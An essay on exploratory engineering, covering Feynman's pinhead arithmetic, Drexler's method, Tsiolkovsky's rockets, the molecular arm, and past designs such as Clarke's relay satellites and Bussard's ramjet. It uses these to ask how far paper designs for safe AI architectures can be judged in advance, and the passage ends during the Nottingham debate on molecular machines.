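# Hypothetical designs as a test of proposed safe AI architectures

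## Exploratory engineering and how AI systems are made

Exploratory engineering is the practice of designing and analysing systems that nobody can yet build, in order to learn what known physical law permits. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler named it while working on molecular machines. He has since turned to artificial intelligence (AI), where laboratories and theorists also often propose architectures for systems that nobody has built. An architecture divides a system into parts and specifies each part's task, inputs, permissions and connections. The proposer argues that a system with this architecture would be safe, perhaps even if it were far more capable than people. What could a detailed design on paper show?

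Engineers usually find out whether a machine is safe by building and testing it. For a very capable AI system, testing may come too late, since the test itself could cause the harm, and some proposals need parts that do not exist yet. It therefore matters how much engineers can work out beforehand. Bridge engineers calculate what load a span will carry before a contractor pours any concrete. Exploratory engineers attempt the same kind of analysis for things that no existing factory can make.

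### Design without a product

Most engineering projects begin with conceptual design, in which a team sketches the whole machine, estimates its weight, strength and power, and drops the versions that cannot work. Nesov points out in *Exploratory Engineering* that exploratory engineering looks much like this phase, but its purpose is to understand what some future manufacturing process could produce rather than to develop a product. A hypothetical design, in this sense, is a specified structure for an unbuilt system, together with an argument that the system would do a stated job under stated conditions.

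A short example of exploratory engineering predates the name. In December 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman gave a talk at the California Institute of Technology, which the institute's magazine printed the next year. In the talk, *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (Feynman, 1960), he asked whether one could write all 24 volumes of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin. A pinhead is a sixteenth of an inch across. If it were magnified 25,000 times in each direction, its area would equal that of all the encyclopaedia's pages, so the text has to shrink by that factor. The smallest detail that matters is a dot in a printed photograph, about 1/120 of an inch wide. After shrinking, the dot is still 80 angstroms across (an angstrom is a ten-billionth of a metre), or about 32 atoms of an ordinary metal, and it covers roughly a thousand atoms. A printer could therefore still vary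 the size of the dots enough to reproduce the pictures.

Feynman's arithmetic settles whether there is room, but a listener could accept both that and his account of reading and still doubt his account of writing. For reading, he used only techniques that laboratories already had. He proposed pressing the raised metal letters into plastic, coating the mould with a thin film of silica, adding gold at an angle so that the letters stand out, dissolving the plastic and looking at the film through an electron microscope. For writing, he admitted that no standard technique existed. He suggested running the microscope's lenses in reverse to focus a beam of ions to a tiny spot, conceded that this might be very slow, and offered another method that he was not sure would work.

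Later in the talk, Feynman replaced the pictures of pages with a code of metal spots that stored only the information. He estimated that all the world's books held about 10^15 bits and allowed 100 atoms for each bit, so that a few stray atoms would not destroy the record. A cube of the resulting 10^17 atoms has about 460,000 along each edge. At roughly 2.5 angstroms per atom, the edge is a little over a tenth of a millimetre, which agrees with his figure of one two-hundredth of an inch. He described his subject as "what could be done if the laws are what we think", and distinguished it from anti-gravity, which would need the laws to be different.

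Feynman also distinguished the limits of one kind of lens from the limits set by the physics of electrons. The electron microscopes of 1959 could resolve about 10 angstroms, too coarse to read a code written in single atoms. Theorems showed that their lenses could hardly do better, but those theorems applied only to lenses whose fields are symmetrical about an axis and do not change with time. The electron's wavelength in such a microscope was about a twentieth of an angstrom, which left plenty of room for improvement, so he challenged the audience to find another kind of lens.

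Drexler made a discipline out of this sort of reasoning. In 1981 he published a paper on building complex structures to atomic precision by redesigning protein molecules, and in 1986 a popular book, *Engines of Creation*. A history by the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded, credits him with the name "exploratory engineering" for the study of manufacturing possibilities limited only by natural law. His doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (Drexler, 1991), became the basis of a technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992). An appendix to the book covers the method, which he also calls "theoretical applied science". According to Phoenix, in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*, the appendix gives the practice the modest aim of establishing lower bounds on performance, meaning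 levels that at least one possible device reaches and better devices may exceed. The *About the Author* page of Drexler's newsletter (AI Prospects) describes his current work on AI as applying the same analytical methods.

Nick Szabo (1994), in *Theoretical Applied Science*, compared exploratory engineering to theoretical computer science. A theoretical computer scientist starts from an abstract machine, works out which problems are easy, hard or impossible for it, and leaves others to write the programs. An exploratory engineer starts from mature physics and does the same for hardware. Szabo excluded wormholes because the theory behind them is too new. He also excluded a dramatic improvement in long-range weather forecasting because it would take new science, which exploratory engineering can't assume, however careful the design.

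### Possibility and forecast

Szabo said that an exploratory design shows what *can* happen and leaves open what *will*, though people often take it for a prediction. *My Critique Of Drexler*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a passage in which Drexler draws much the same distinction. He writes that the method explores "the timeless implications of known physical law" and leaves aside the consequences of human action, which depend on time. For example, physical law determines whether an encyclopaedia can fit on a pinhead, regardless of the year, but whether anybody writes one there depends on money, rival methods and taste.

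Even careful writers easily mix claims about what is physically possible with forecasts. Feynman imagined telling Caltech's librarian that in ten years all 120,000 of her volumes would fit on a single library card. His arithmetic supports the claim that they would fit, but nothing in the talk supports the ten-year timescale. The Foresight Institute's history expresses confidence that any technology that matters to business or to armies will eventually be developed as far as physics allows, while granting that nobody can reliably foresee the route, the date or the price. This confident claim is also a forecast, because it rests on a view of how firms and armies compete, which a reader can reject without disputing the physics.

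Drexler's own predictions illustrate the gap between showing that a technology is possible and predicting when it will exist. A commenter on *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recalls thirty-year forecasts that seven futurists made in 1995, and says Drexler's did worst. According to the commenter, he expected that by 2026 there would be complete molecular assemblers, patients revived from cryonic storage, uploaded minds and a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system. This summary is second-hand, but if it is accurate, the forecasts failed badly, which is a good reason to distrust Drexler's dates. It is much weaker evidence about whether an assembler is possible, because the missed date doesn't show whether the calculations were sound but nobody paid for the intermediate steps, or whether they contained a mistake that nobody has yet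 had occasion to run into.

The claim that an AI system divided up in a certain way could do valuable work safely is separate from the claim that laboratories will divide their systems that way. Commercial pressure matters a great deal to the second claim and hardly at all to the first. Drexler labels his recent essays on AI with this distinction in mind. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (AI Prospects), he describes his work as conditional analysis, in which he assumes a good outcome and reasons backward to what it would require, without estimating how likely that outcome is.

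### What people write and what training produces

To judge a hypothetical design for an AI system, we need to know which parts of such a system people actually design. For example, an assistant that answers email for an online shop and can issue refunds consists of a language model, which is a type of neural network, surrounded by ordinary software.

A neural network is a very large mathematical function. It receives text as a list of numbers, multiplies them by a table of numbers called weights, applies a simple fixed operation to the result, and repeats this through many layers until it produces an output. Engineers decide how many layers there are and how they connect, and specify this in readable code that can be quite short. But a single table that turns 4,096 numbers into 4,096 others holds about 16.8 million weights, and a model contains many such tables. GPT-3, which OpenAI released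 in 2020, had 175 billion weights, and some later models have more than a trillion.

Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. The developers then choose two more things, the data and the training objective, which is a score for how well the network is doing. In the first and longest stage of training a language model, the objective is usually to predict the next fragment of text. The model assigns a probability *p* to the fragment that really comes next, and the penalty, or loss, is −log *p*. If the model gave the right fragment a probability of one half, the loss is about 0.69; if it gave one in a hundred, about 4.6. For every weight *w*, the training program calculates how a tiny change in that weight would change the average loss *L* on a batch of text, and then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

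*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

The small number η sets the step size. The program repeats this over enormous quantities of text. In later stages, the developers use other objectives, training the model on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its answers, or problems where a program can check the result, so that outputs that score well become more likely.

People (these days often with AI tools) wrote the network code and the update rule and selected the data and the scoring, but training set the weights. None of the billions of weights records an engineer's decision that a customer with a broken kettle deserves a refund. The assistant's handling of that customer comes from a great many weights acting together on the particular email. A part whose behaviour comes from weights set by training, not from rules written by its makers, is a learned component. Automation does not change this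 much. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, lists cases in which a search program found better network structures than people had, and observes that people still had to define the space the program searched. In doing so they chose the conditions under which something would emerge, as they do when they choose training data.

Programmers then write the surrounding software. For the shop's assistant, this code passes each email to the model, lets it look up an order, and carries out a refund when the model's output requests one. The programmers set permissions so that the assistant can read only one customer's orders, and they add checks, such as requiring an employee to approve any refund above 50 dollars. Most developers also give the model written instructions in plain English about the shop and its policies.

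A person wrote those instructions, but their effect depends on the weights. Suppose the 50-dollar limit appears only in the instructions. The model may follow it nearly always, but the developers can find out how often only by testing it, and an unusual email may lead it to exceed the limit. If the limit is in the refund code, a request for 500 dollars fails whatever the model outputs, and a programmer can confirm this by reading the code. The code may still have bugs, and its author may not have considered that a customer could get eleven refunds of 49 dollars each, but the author can in principle find these faults by inspection before any customer writes in.

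Once training ends, developers normally deploy the model with its weights fixed. Drexler emphasises this separation in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, noting that a frozen model performs without modifying itself and that developers can copy it and combine it with other models into larger systems. The deployed system may still change its behaviour over time, for instance if the software lets the model save notes and read them later, but these notes pass through a channel that programmers built and can monitor or close.

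Proposals for safe architectures deal mostly with the software that people write, which determines which model gets each task, what the model may see, and who checks its output. The main objection to judging such designs in advance arises because they also include learned components.

### Services and agents

In this debate, a service is an AI system that delivers a bounded result for a task, using bounded time and resources. Drexler's standard example is translation, where the job ends once the system has translated the text. A superb translator might need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and human psychology, but Drexler argues that it could apply all this knowledge to the page at hand without planning for anything beyond it. He defines services by function, so the designer starts with a desired behaviour and asks what could implement it, rather than starting with a complex system and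 asking how it will behave.

An agent is an AI system that chooses actions over time in pursuit of a goal. For example, an assistant asked to find you a flat might watch the listings, write to landlords, book viewings, and move on to another district when it notices that your budget is too low for the first, continuing until it finds one. Nobody specifies these steps, and each depends on what happened earlier.

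Agents and services overlap. If the flat-hunter must stop after two weeks and may send no more than thirty messages, it pursues a goal and also delivers a bounded result. Drexler accepts this. In comprehensive AI services (CAIS), his 2019 model of how general capability could come from many services together, agents are one class of product among others. He mainly contrasts services with systems that pursue open-ended goals over an unlimited period, as does an entry on the forum LessWrong. Companies now use "agent" more loosely, for almost any model that can use tools over several steps. A coding "agent" that repairs one fault and then stops is close to a service in Drexler's sense. The same weights can serve in both roles. A developer can quickly turn the model that translates a letter into an agent by giving it a mailbox, a goal and a program that keeps calling it.

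## Calculation from known physics and what makes it a design

Exploratory engineers cannot build a machine to check their calculations, so much depends on what they allow into the design. In a passage that Phoenix quotes from the appendix on method in *Nanosystems*, Drexler starts with an easy rule: reject any device that would violate the second law of thermodynamics, such as an engine that runs forever on the warmth of the surrounding air. He then adopts a stricter rule and rejects any device that lacks adequate support, including any that needs a material stronger than those known or described by accepted physical models.

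Whether the space elevator, a cable reaching from the ground to beyond geostationary orbit, qualifies depends on the choice of rule. An encyclopaedia article at WordDisk lists it among the science-fiction devices that may be impossible for lack of strong enough materials. Each piece of the cable has to hold up everything below it, so the cable must thicken with height. Suppose the fibre has density ρ and strength *S*, and *U* is the energy it takes to raise a kilogram to geostationary height, about 48.5 million joules after allowing for the Earth's spin. The cross-section must then grow by a factor of e^(ρ*U*/*S*) between the ground and that height. For Kevlar, the fibre in body armour, the factor is about 270 million, so a cable of one square millimetre at the ground would need a cross-section of about 270 square metres at geostationary height. With a fibre ten times as strong for its weight,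 the factor would be only 7. The second law doesn't forbid such a fibre, so the elevator passes the easy rule. It fails the stricter rule until somebody shows that engineers could have such a cable, though failing that rule doesn't mean it is impossible.

Drexler's aim of finding lower bounds is modest for a logical reason, which he gives in his book *Radical Abundance* (quoted in Goodreads' *Radical Abundance Quotes*). A physical theory must hold for all physical systems, so one counterexample can disprove it, whereas a design only has to show that some possible system does the job, which one good example can prove. For instance, one rocket is enough to show that rockets can reach a certain level of performance, but to find the best that any rocket could do, an engineer would have to reason about every possible rocket, including kinds that nobody has thought of.

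The same book tells exploratory engineers to "Ask only questions that current science can answer". They can often do this because they choose the question. If a model's predictions may be wrong by 10 percent for reasons nobody understands, an engineer can add a 50 percent margin of safety and carry on, whereas a scientist would still have the error to explain.

In *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing*, Drexler applies calculation from known physics to molecules. A protein's shape depends on a delicate balance of energies, so a small error in the model can give the wrong fold. He therefore works with stiff frameworks of strong bonds, where a small error in the calculated forces hardly changes the shape. He admits that the structures that are easiest to model will be among the hardest to make, and that with current tools researchers must choose between designs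 that laboratories could aim for and designs that theorists can analyse reliably.

The appendix also has sections headed "Confidence despite reduced detail" and "Unique answers (and confidence from 'uncertainty')". Drexler argues along these lines in *Radical Abundance* that when scientists have several plausible theories, all but one must be wrong, whereas engineers benefit from having several designs that would work. If steel, aluminium and titanium would all make a strong enough fuel tank, an engineer can be confident about the tank without knowing which metal the builders will choose. And if the tank could weigh twice the estimate without spoiling the design, the engineer can be confident in the design before working out details such as the rivets.

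### A rocket to orbit

Drexler's model case is the analysis of space rockets that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published in 1903. Drexler considers it a masterpiece of exploratory engineering, according to a review of *Radical Abundance* at Fourmilab.

A rocket gains speed by throwing mass backwards. If a rocket of mass *m* expels a small mass d*m* at speed *v*ₑ, conservation of momentum means that it speeds up by *v*ₑ · d*m*/*m*. Each kilogram of propellant therefore adds more speed as the rocket gets lighter. Adding up these gains from the full mass *m*₀ to the empty mass *m*₁ gives Tsiolkovsky's equation:

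Δ*v* = *v*ₑ ln(*m*₀/*m*₁)

Reaching a low orbit takes a Δ*v* of about 9.4 kilometres per second, of which roughly 7.8 is orbital speed and most of the rest makes up for gravity and air resistance during the climb. Hydrogen burning with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, so the rocket must weigh about 8.5 times as much full as empty. At an exhaust speed of 1 kilometre per second, a little better than gunpowder, the ratio is about 12,000, and nobody can make tanks and engines that weigh so small a fraction of a loaded rocket.

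A ratio of 8.5 is still demanding. Propellant makes up 88 percent of the lift-off weight, leaving 12 percent for tanks, engines, guidance and payload. If an empty stage (the tanks and engines without propellant) weighs a tenth as much as a full one, a single-stage rocket could carry a payload of 2 percent of its lift-off weight. Splitting the rocket into two stages that each supply half the speed, and dropping the first when it is empty, raises the payload to 7.3 percent. The more important difference between the two designs is how they perform when the estimates are wrong.

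| Assumption | Payload, one stage | Payload, two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Empty stage is 10% of full stage, exhaust 4.4 km/s | 2.0% | 7.3% |
| Empty stage is 12% of full stage | none | 6.5% |
| Exhaust 10% slower | none | 5.2% |
| Empty stage is 20% of full stage | none | 3.2% |

The same equation applies to both designs, and the arithmetic for the single stage is correct. But an engineer in 1903 could not have known the weight of an unbuilt tank to within 20 percent, so he would have learned very little from the single-stage result. The two-stage rocket still reaches orbit, with a payload of 1.7 percent, even if the empty stages weigh double the estimate and the exhaust is 10 percent slower.

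Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes Drexler on the engineers of the early twentieth century, who understood the physics of rocket propulsion and could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures with reasonable accuracy. They lacked the metalworking and practical expertise to build large aerospace vehicles, but those who studied the question were confident that multistage chemical rockets could reach orbit.

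The figure of 7.3 percent is a lower bound, and three stages, on the same assumptions, deliver 8.2 percent. A poor design does not show that a goal is impossible. With the exhaust at 1 kilometre per second, a ten-stage rocket could in principle put about one part in 81,000 of its weight into orbit. A one-tonne satellite would then need a rocket of 81,000 tonnes, which is absurd as a project but physically possible.

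The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957 on a rocket that burned kerosene rather than the liquid hydrogen Tsiolkovsky had proposed in 1903. Kerosene and oxygen give an exhaust speed of about 3.3 kilometres per second in a vacuum, and on the assumptions above a two-stage rocket using them would still deliver about 2.4 percent. Tsiolkovsky's conclusion held because it required only one suitable propellant, and there were at least two. Drexler chose this example knowing how it had turned out, so it illustrates the method better than it tests it.

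### A molecular arm at room temperature

The machines in *Nanosystems* would hold reactive molecules and bring them together at chosen places, so that they bond only there. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* lists the performance Drexler proposes, including positioning to about 0.1 nanometres, roughly the width of a hydrogen atom. Everything jitters at room temperature, so the design depends on whether a machine's arm could hold still enough to position molecules that precisely.

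For this purpose an engineer can treat the arm as a spring. Its stiffness *k*ₛ is the force needed to push the tip aside by a given distance, in newtons per metre. A spring pushed aside by a distance *x* stores an energy of ½*k*ₛ*x*². In any one direction, heat gives it an average stored energy of ½*kT*, where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Setting the two equal gives the typical displacement of the tip:

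σ = √(*kT*/*k*ₛ)

At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, *kT* is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre jitters by about 0.02 nanometres. With a tolerance of 0.1 nanometres, the margin is 4.9 standard deviations. If the arm turns out to be half as stiff, the jitter rises to 0.029 nanometres and the margin falls to 3.5.

The margin shrinks only with the square root of the stiffness, but the error rate rises sharply because the displacements follow a bell curve, whose tails fall away steeply. With a margin of 4.9 standard deviations, the tip is out of tolerance in a given direction about once in 1.1 million random checks. At 3.5, it is out about once in 2,000. Drexler proposes more than a million operations per second for each device. If each operation amounts to one random check, the stiffer arm misplaces about one molecule every second and the softer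 arm about 500. Even 4.9 standard deviations, which would satisfy most experimenters, is a poor margin for a machine that works this fast.

Drexler asks for much more. He considers a stiffness of at least 20 newtons per metre achievable with careful design, and takes 0.15 nanometres as a typical tolerance. The jitter is then about 0.014 nanometres, so the tolerance is more than ten standard deviations. He usually states the requirement in terms of energy, asking that it take more than 50 times *kT* to push the tip out of tolerance. With these figures it takes 2.25 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, or 54 times *kT*. If the real stiffness were only half the estimate, the arm would fail his criterion, but the tip would still be out of tolerance in only about two of every ten trillion checks.

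A designer who specifies a stiffness also has to describe an object that would have it. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) model the wall that supports the moving parts of a molecular assembler as a square plate clamped at its edges, with a bending stiffness of *Eh*³/(12*L*²(1 − ν²)). *E* measures how strongly the material resists stretching, *h* is the plate's thickness, *L* is its width, and ν measures how much the material narrows when stretched. For a film elsewhere in the design, they take *E* as 1.05 × 10¹² newtons per square metre and ν as about 0.1. With those values, a plate 100 nanometres wide and 10 thick has a stiffness of about 9 newtons per metre. Because stiffness increases with the cube of thickness, a plate a little over 13 nanometres thick has a stiffness above 20 newtons per metre. A designer who finds the jitter too large can therefore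 reduce it by making the plate thicker, and can calculate how much extra material that requires.

The spring calculation deals with only one way the arm could fail. It leaves open whether the tip will hold a molecule firmly and then let it go. Drexler says that engineers must analyse this step as a chemical reaction, not as the work of little mechanical fingers. He points out that ribosomes, which build proteins in living cells, already perform each of the basic operations, though in a very different setting. Experts still dispute whether *Nanosystems* is right as a whole. In *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, Rintamaki (2024) finds that the mathematics works well enough "to be interesting" but that researchers have published only a handful of relevant experiments.

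### Six tests of a design

The six design tests below summarize Drexler's and Szabo's rules and what the two calculations show. Neither man sets out a checklist, and neither has endorsed this one.

1. The author specifies a structure. For the rocket, this means the number of stages, the propellants and the weight of each empty stage. "A vehicle with enough thrust" describes a wish.
2. The author derives the behaviour from validated models, meaning models that people have already checked against measurements of other things. Tsiolkovsky used Newton's mechanics, which had been in service for two centuries.
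3. The margins are larger than the likely error of the models. The two-stage rocket passes and the single-stage rocket fails, although the same equation describes both.
4. The parts fit together, so that each one gets what it needs from the others and the whole performs as the author claims.
5. The author states the function and the conditions. The arm has to place molecules within a given tolerance at 300 kelvin, and its jitter would be larger in an oven.
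6. The author names a finding that would refute the design. The two-stage rocket carries nothing if an empty stage has to weigh more than about 34 percent of a full one. The arm fails Drexler's own criterion if its stiffness is below about 18 newtons per metre.

The fourth test is the easiest to forget, since each part can look excellent by itself. Drexler notes that the parts of a small machine move at about the same speed as those of a large one but travel shorter distances. A machine a millionth the size can therefore repeat its motion a million times as often and process its own weight in material a million times as fast. But a molecular factory has to assemble small parts into larger ones, and those into larger ones still, and the last and largest step limits the factory's speed. He therefore estimates that the whole factory would turn out products only about as fast, for its weight,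 as the final assembly line of an ordinary one. He also lists what the rest of the system must provide, such as power, cooling, purified raw materials and enough spare capacity to keep working when parts break.

Freitas and Merkle include a rule similar to the fifth test in their list of good design principles. They want designers to state every assumption and trade-off, so that readers can compare these with what they know and see where research would help most. Szabo's "exploratory business plans", which are spreadsheets of costs for ventures that nobody can start yet, are a good example. One of his plans, for mining gold on Mars, assumed that prospectors would find ore as rich as Earth's was in prehistoric times, so readers can see what kind of survey result would prove the plan wrong.

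Szabo's two exclusions, wormholes and long-range weather forecasting, both fail the second test because they require new science. Forecasting is the more instructive case because the basic physics of moving air is old and well tested. It also fails on margins. If small errors in a forecast double every two days, an error of a tenth of a degree today grows to more than three degrees in ten days, and in three weeks the forecast is worthless. A rocket engineer who gets the exhaust speed wrong by 10% loses some payload. A forecaster has no such margin for error and cannot add one, since nobody can redesign the atmosphere to make it more predictable. Drexler was free to choose a more predictable design, and he chose stiff frameworks over proteins.

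### The charge of armchair speculation

Some critics reject exploratory engineering whatever checklist it follows. According to a WordDisk article that names none of them, they dismiss it as "mere armchair speculation" with a computer to help. The article says that critics often see no boundary between speculation and realistic design, and that proponents often cannot say where it lies. The critics also argue that, without a path to building the device, a model provides no evidence that anybody can build it, even if the model is consistent with itself and with the laws of science. They compare Drexler's hoped-for "assembler breakthrough" to a cartoon in which a scientist's chain of equations contains the step "then a miracle occurs".

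The two-stage rocket answers the broader complaint. An engineer of the time could have explained how it differs from a story about a trip to the Moon. The rocket has a stated weight for each part, a tested law that connects the weights to the speed, and room for large mistakes. The single-stage rocket is not a design in this sense, or is only barely one, as a reader can find out by changing one number by a fifth.

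The argument about paths is harder to answer, because "can be built" combines two claims: that the device would work if somebody assembled it, and that some sequence of steps leads from existing tools to the finished device. Tsiolkovsky's equation supports only the first claim for the rocket, but the second was also plausible, since the builders needed larger tanks, better pumps and hotter engines, and industry already made smaller or cruder versions of most of these. The second claim is much harder to support for the molecular arm, because only a machine with roughly the arm's own abilities could easily make it, and the arm's stiffness of 20 newtons per metre has no bearing on where the first such machine would come from. Critics are right that the jitter calculation provides no evidence about whether a path exists, but they are wrong if they conclude that it provides no evidence at all,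 because a jitter of half a nanometre would have ruled out the design even if there were a way to build it.

Proponents reply, in the same article, that there are so many possible ways to build the device that at least one must be free of fatal flaws. This depends on whether the routes can fail independently. If five routes each have an independent 30 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83 percent. If all five need the same unproven tool, and that tool has a 30 percent chance of working, the chance of success is at most 30 percent, however many routes people add. The rocket's alternative fuels were close to independent, because chemists could test each without the other. Proposals for the first assembler may well share a weak point, and having many of them doesn't rule that out.

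Having a path to building a design does not mean that anybody will take it. The Fourmilab review gives the example of a particle accelerator around the equator, which engineers could surely build with unlimited money and a few decades. Overcoming Bias accepted that physical law allows Drexler's manufacturing, but in 2013 guessed that it was one to three centuries away.

Mody (2004), in *Small, but Determined*, a study of how nanotechnologists think about the future, observes that much of the world they work in exists so far only in computer simulations. This makes faulty ideas harder to catch. In most sciences, measurements eventually expose them, but a simulation can do so only to the extent that somebody has checked its underlying model against real measurements on similar enough systems. Simulating a stiff diamond-like rod is therefore a better test than simulating an untried chemical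 reaction at its tip, even if both simulations produce equally impressive images.

Phoenix would place the burden on critics at this stage. Scientists should look for specific errors, and if they find none, they should say "I don't know" and let engineers try. This is fair for a calculation that many competent people have gone through. It is less convincing for a long design that few have read closely, since its errors may simply have gone unnoticed. Phoenix's position is also hard to reconcile with Drexler's stricter rule, under which designers must support their own designs and cannot rely on the fact that nobody has refuted them.

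A reader can usually say yes or no to whether an author has specified a structure, stated its function and named a fact that would refute the design. Validation, margins and fit are matters of degree, and reasonable people will set different thresholds for them. The two-stage rocket passes comfortably. The arm does well on jitter, but other calculations must cover its chemistry. The space elevator has a definite structure and sound equations but no cable that satisfies them, and wormholes lack even a validated model. An author cannot average the results, because a rocket with a precisely known exhaust speed but no workable tank cannot fly. A design therefore deserves only as much confidence as its least certain essential part.

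## How past hypothetical designs fared

Tsiolkovsky's rocket is a favorable example, because Drexler chose it after rockets had flown. Other people have published detailed designs for machines that nobody could build at the time, and after a few decades it is often clear which of their assumptions held and which part of the design failed.

### Relay satellites

In October 1945 Arthur C. Clarke, a British radar officer who later became famous for science fiction, published a plan for relaying radio and television around the world. He wanted three stations, equally spaced above the equator, at the height where one orbit takes one day. A station there stays above the same spot on the ground, so an aerial can point at it permanently. The radius of the orbit follows from Newton's law of gravity:

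*r*³ = *GMT*²/(4π²)

*G* is the gravitational constant, *M* is the Earth's mass and *T* is the time the Earth takes to turn once. These values put the station about 42,200 kilometres from the Earth's centre, where it has a view of a little over 81 degrees of the globe in every direction. Three such stations cover everything between about 72 degrees north and 72 degrees south.

Clarke assumed that rockets much larger than the German V-2 would follow, and that each station would have a crew. Radio equipment in 1945 used glass valves that burned out, so someone had to be there to replace them. Syncom 3, which NASA launched in August 1964 and placed over the Pacific, weighed about 40 kilograms and had no crew, since transistors had replaced most of the valves by then. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay defending exploratory engineering, counts Clarke as about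 19 years ahead of events.

Clarke's orbit and coverage rested on mechanics that astronomers had checked for centuries, and he stated exactly what the stations were for. His mistake about the crew did no harm, because the relay worked just as well without one. His crewed station was a lower bound in Drexler's sense, and engineers found something lighter and cheaper. But a reader who took the article as a forecast would have wrongly expected people to live in orbit above the equator.

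### The interstellar ramjet

In 1960, the American physicist Robert Bussard proposed a starship that would carry no fuel. A magnetic funnel would collect the thin hydrogen between the stars, a reactor would fuse it into helium, and the ship would expel the helium behind it. The ship would therefore avoid a rocket's high ratio of fueled to empty mass.

The basic sums look good, and energy and momentum both balance. Suppose space contains one hydrogen atom per cubic centimetre. At a tenth of the speed of light, a funnel 2,000 kilometres across would collect about 160 grams of hydrogen a second. Fusion turns about 0.7 percent of the hydrogen's mass into energy. If all of this energy went into speeding up the gas as it passed through, the gas would leave at nearly 16 percent of light speed, and the thrust would accelerate a 1,000-tonne ship at about a quarter of the Earth's gravity.

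But the reactor needs time to burn the gas. A proton in the core of the Sun typically takes billions of years to fuse. To hold the hydrogen long enough, the ship must bring it almost to rest relative to the ship, which creates drag. Bussard assumed that the ship would recover the energy released by slowing the gas. If that energy is lost as heat, only the fusion energy drives the exhaust, which then leaves at no more than 12 percent of light speed. When the ship travels faster than that, the drag exceeds the thrust. In 1978 Thomas Heppenheimer calculated that a reactor burning ordinary hydrogen would also radiate about a billion times more power than it produced.

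The funnel fared no better. John Fishback found in 1969 that the strength of the magnet's materials limits how fast the ship can go. In the 1980s Dana Andrews and Robert Zubrin calculated that a magnetic scoop would push aside far more gas than it collected, producing more drag than thrust, and they proposed using it as a brake instead. In 2022 Peter Schattschneider and Albert Jackson re-examined Fishback's version and found that a thrust of ten million newtons would require a funnel about 4,000 kilometres wide and 150 million kilometres long, the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

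Bussard specified a structure and a function, and his energy and momentum balance was correct, so the design would have passed a check of conservation laws alone. It failed because the parts did not fit together (the scoop that fed the engine also slowed the ship) and because no validated model described the reactor.

### Quantum error correction

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, physical systems that can be in a combination of two states at once. Almost any disturbance damages that combination. In 1996 the physicists Serge Haroche and Jean-Michel Raimond asked in print whether quantum computing was a dream or a nightmare, and many colleagues shared their doubts. An ordinary computer can keep spare copies of its data, but an unknown quantum state cannot be copied.

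Peter Shor had found a way around this in 1995. He spread the information in one qubit over nine, so that certain measurements would reveal which qubit had gone wrong without revealing the information itself. Correction takes extra operations, however, and each of these can add errors of its own. In the next few years several groups, among them Dorit Aharonov and Michael Ben-Or, proved that correction still wins if the error rate *p* of each operation is below some threshold *p*ₜ. In the simplest scheme, engineers protect the qubits with a code, then protect the coded qubits with the same code, and so on. After *k* rounds, the error rate is roughly

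*p*ₜ(*p*/*p*ₜ)^(2^*k*)

If operations have an error rate of half the threshold, four rounds reduce it to about 1/65,000 of the threshold. At twice the threshold, every round increases the error rate. The proofs assume that errors occur mostly independently and that the machine can work on many qubits at once. They don't show whether anyone can build operations that are accurate enough.

In December 2024 researchers at Google published an experiment that ran below the threshold on a superconducting chip. Each time they enlarged the code by one step, the error rate fell by a factor of 2.14. Their largest version used 101 qubits to store one, with an error rate of 0.143 percent per cycle, and the stored qubit lasted 2.4 times as long as the best single qubit on the chip. At the same rate of improvement, reaching one error per million cycles would take about 1,457 physical qubits per protected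 qubit. A Harvard-led group then went below the threshold with neutral atoms held by lasers, so the result doesn't depend on one kind of hardware.

The theorists stated an error rate below which quantum error correction would work, and experimenters took almost thirty years to get below it. The theory assumes that errors are independent, which could still cause trouble. When Google's team ran a simpler code for longer, bursts of errors that hit many qubits together appeared about once an hour and stopped the error rate from falling further.

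### Fat fingers, sticky fingers and dirt

Molecular manufacturing has been disputed for more than thirty years, and its feasibility is still unsettled. Its best-known critic, the chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that no machine could build things by moving atoms one at a time. As Rintamaki summarises the exchange, Smalley's "fat fingers" objection was that a reaction requires control of ten or so atoms at once, and there is no room for that many manipulators. His "sticky fingers" objection was that an atom would stick to the manipulator and could not be released. Drexler answered the first objection by saying that a reaction requires control of only about three atoms, and the second by citing experiments in which people had already put atoms where they wanted them.

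Drexler's replies refute Smalley's claim that this kind of chemistry is impossible, but they don't establish which reactions work or how often. An atom moves from the tool to the workpiece if its bond to the tool breaks before its bond to the workpiece does. Whether it sticks to the tool therefore depends on the particular atoms, and someone has to calculate or measure this for every step of a design.

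Two physicists at British universities made objections that are harder to answer. Scott, Jones and Moriarty (2005), in *Nanotechnology*, published a debate at the University of Nottingham between critics and supporters of Drexler's plan. Supporters often point to living cells, which are full of molecular machines. Richard Jones agreed that cells prove such machines possible, but said that they work on a different principle from Drexler's. For a gear in a factory, force equals mass times acceleration. For a protein in water, friction and random blows from water molecules dominate:

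force = −γ*v* + random force

Here *v* is the protein's speed and γ measures the friction. Inertia hardly matters. Proteins are floppy and use collisions with surrounding molecules to change shape, whereas Drexler's machines are designed to be stiff enough to resist them. The success of one approach is therefore weak evidence for the other. John Storrs Hall, who worked on designs like Drexler's, answered that bacteria do have shafts, motors and propellers.

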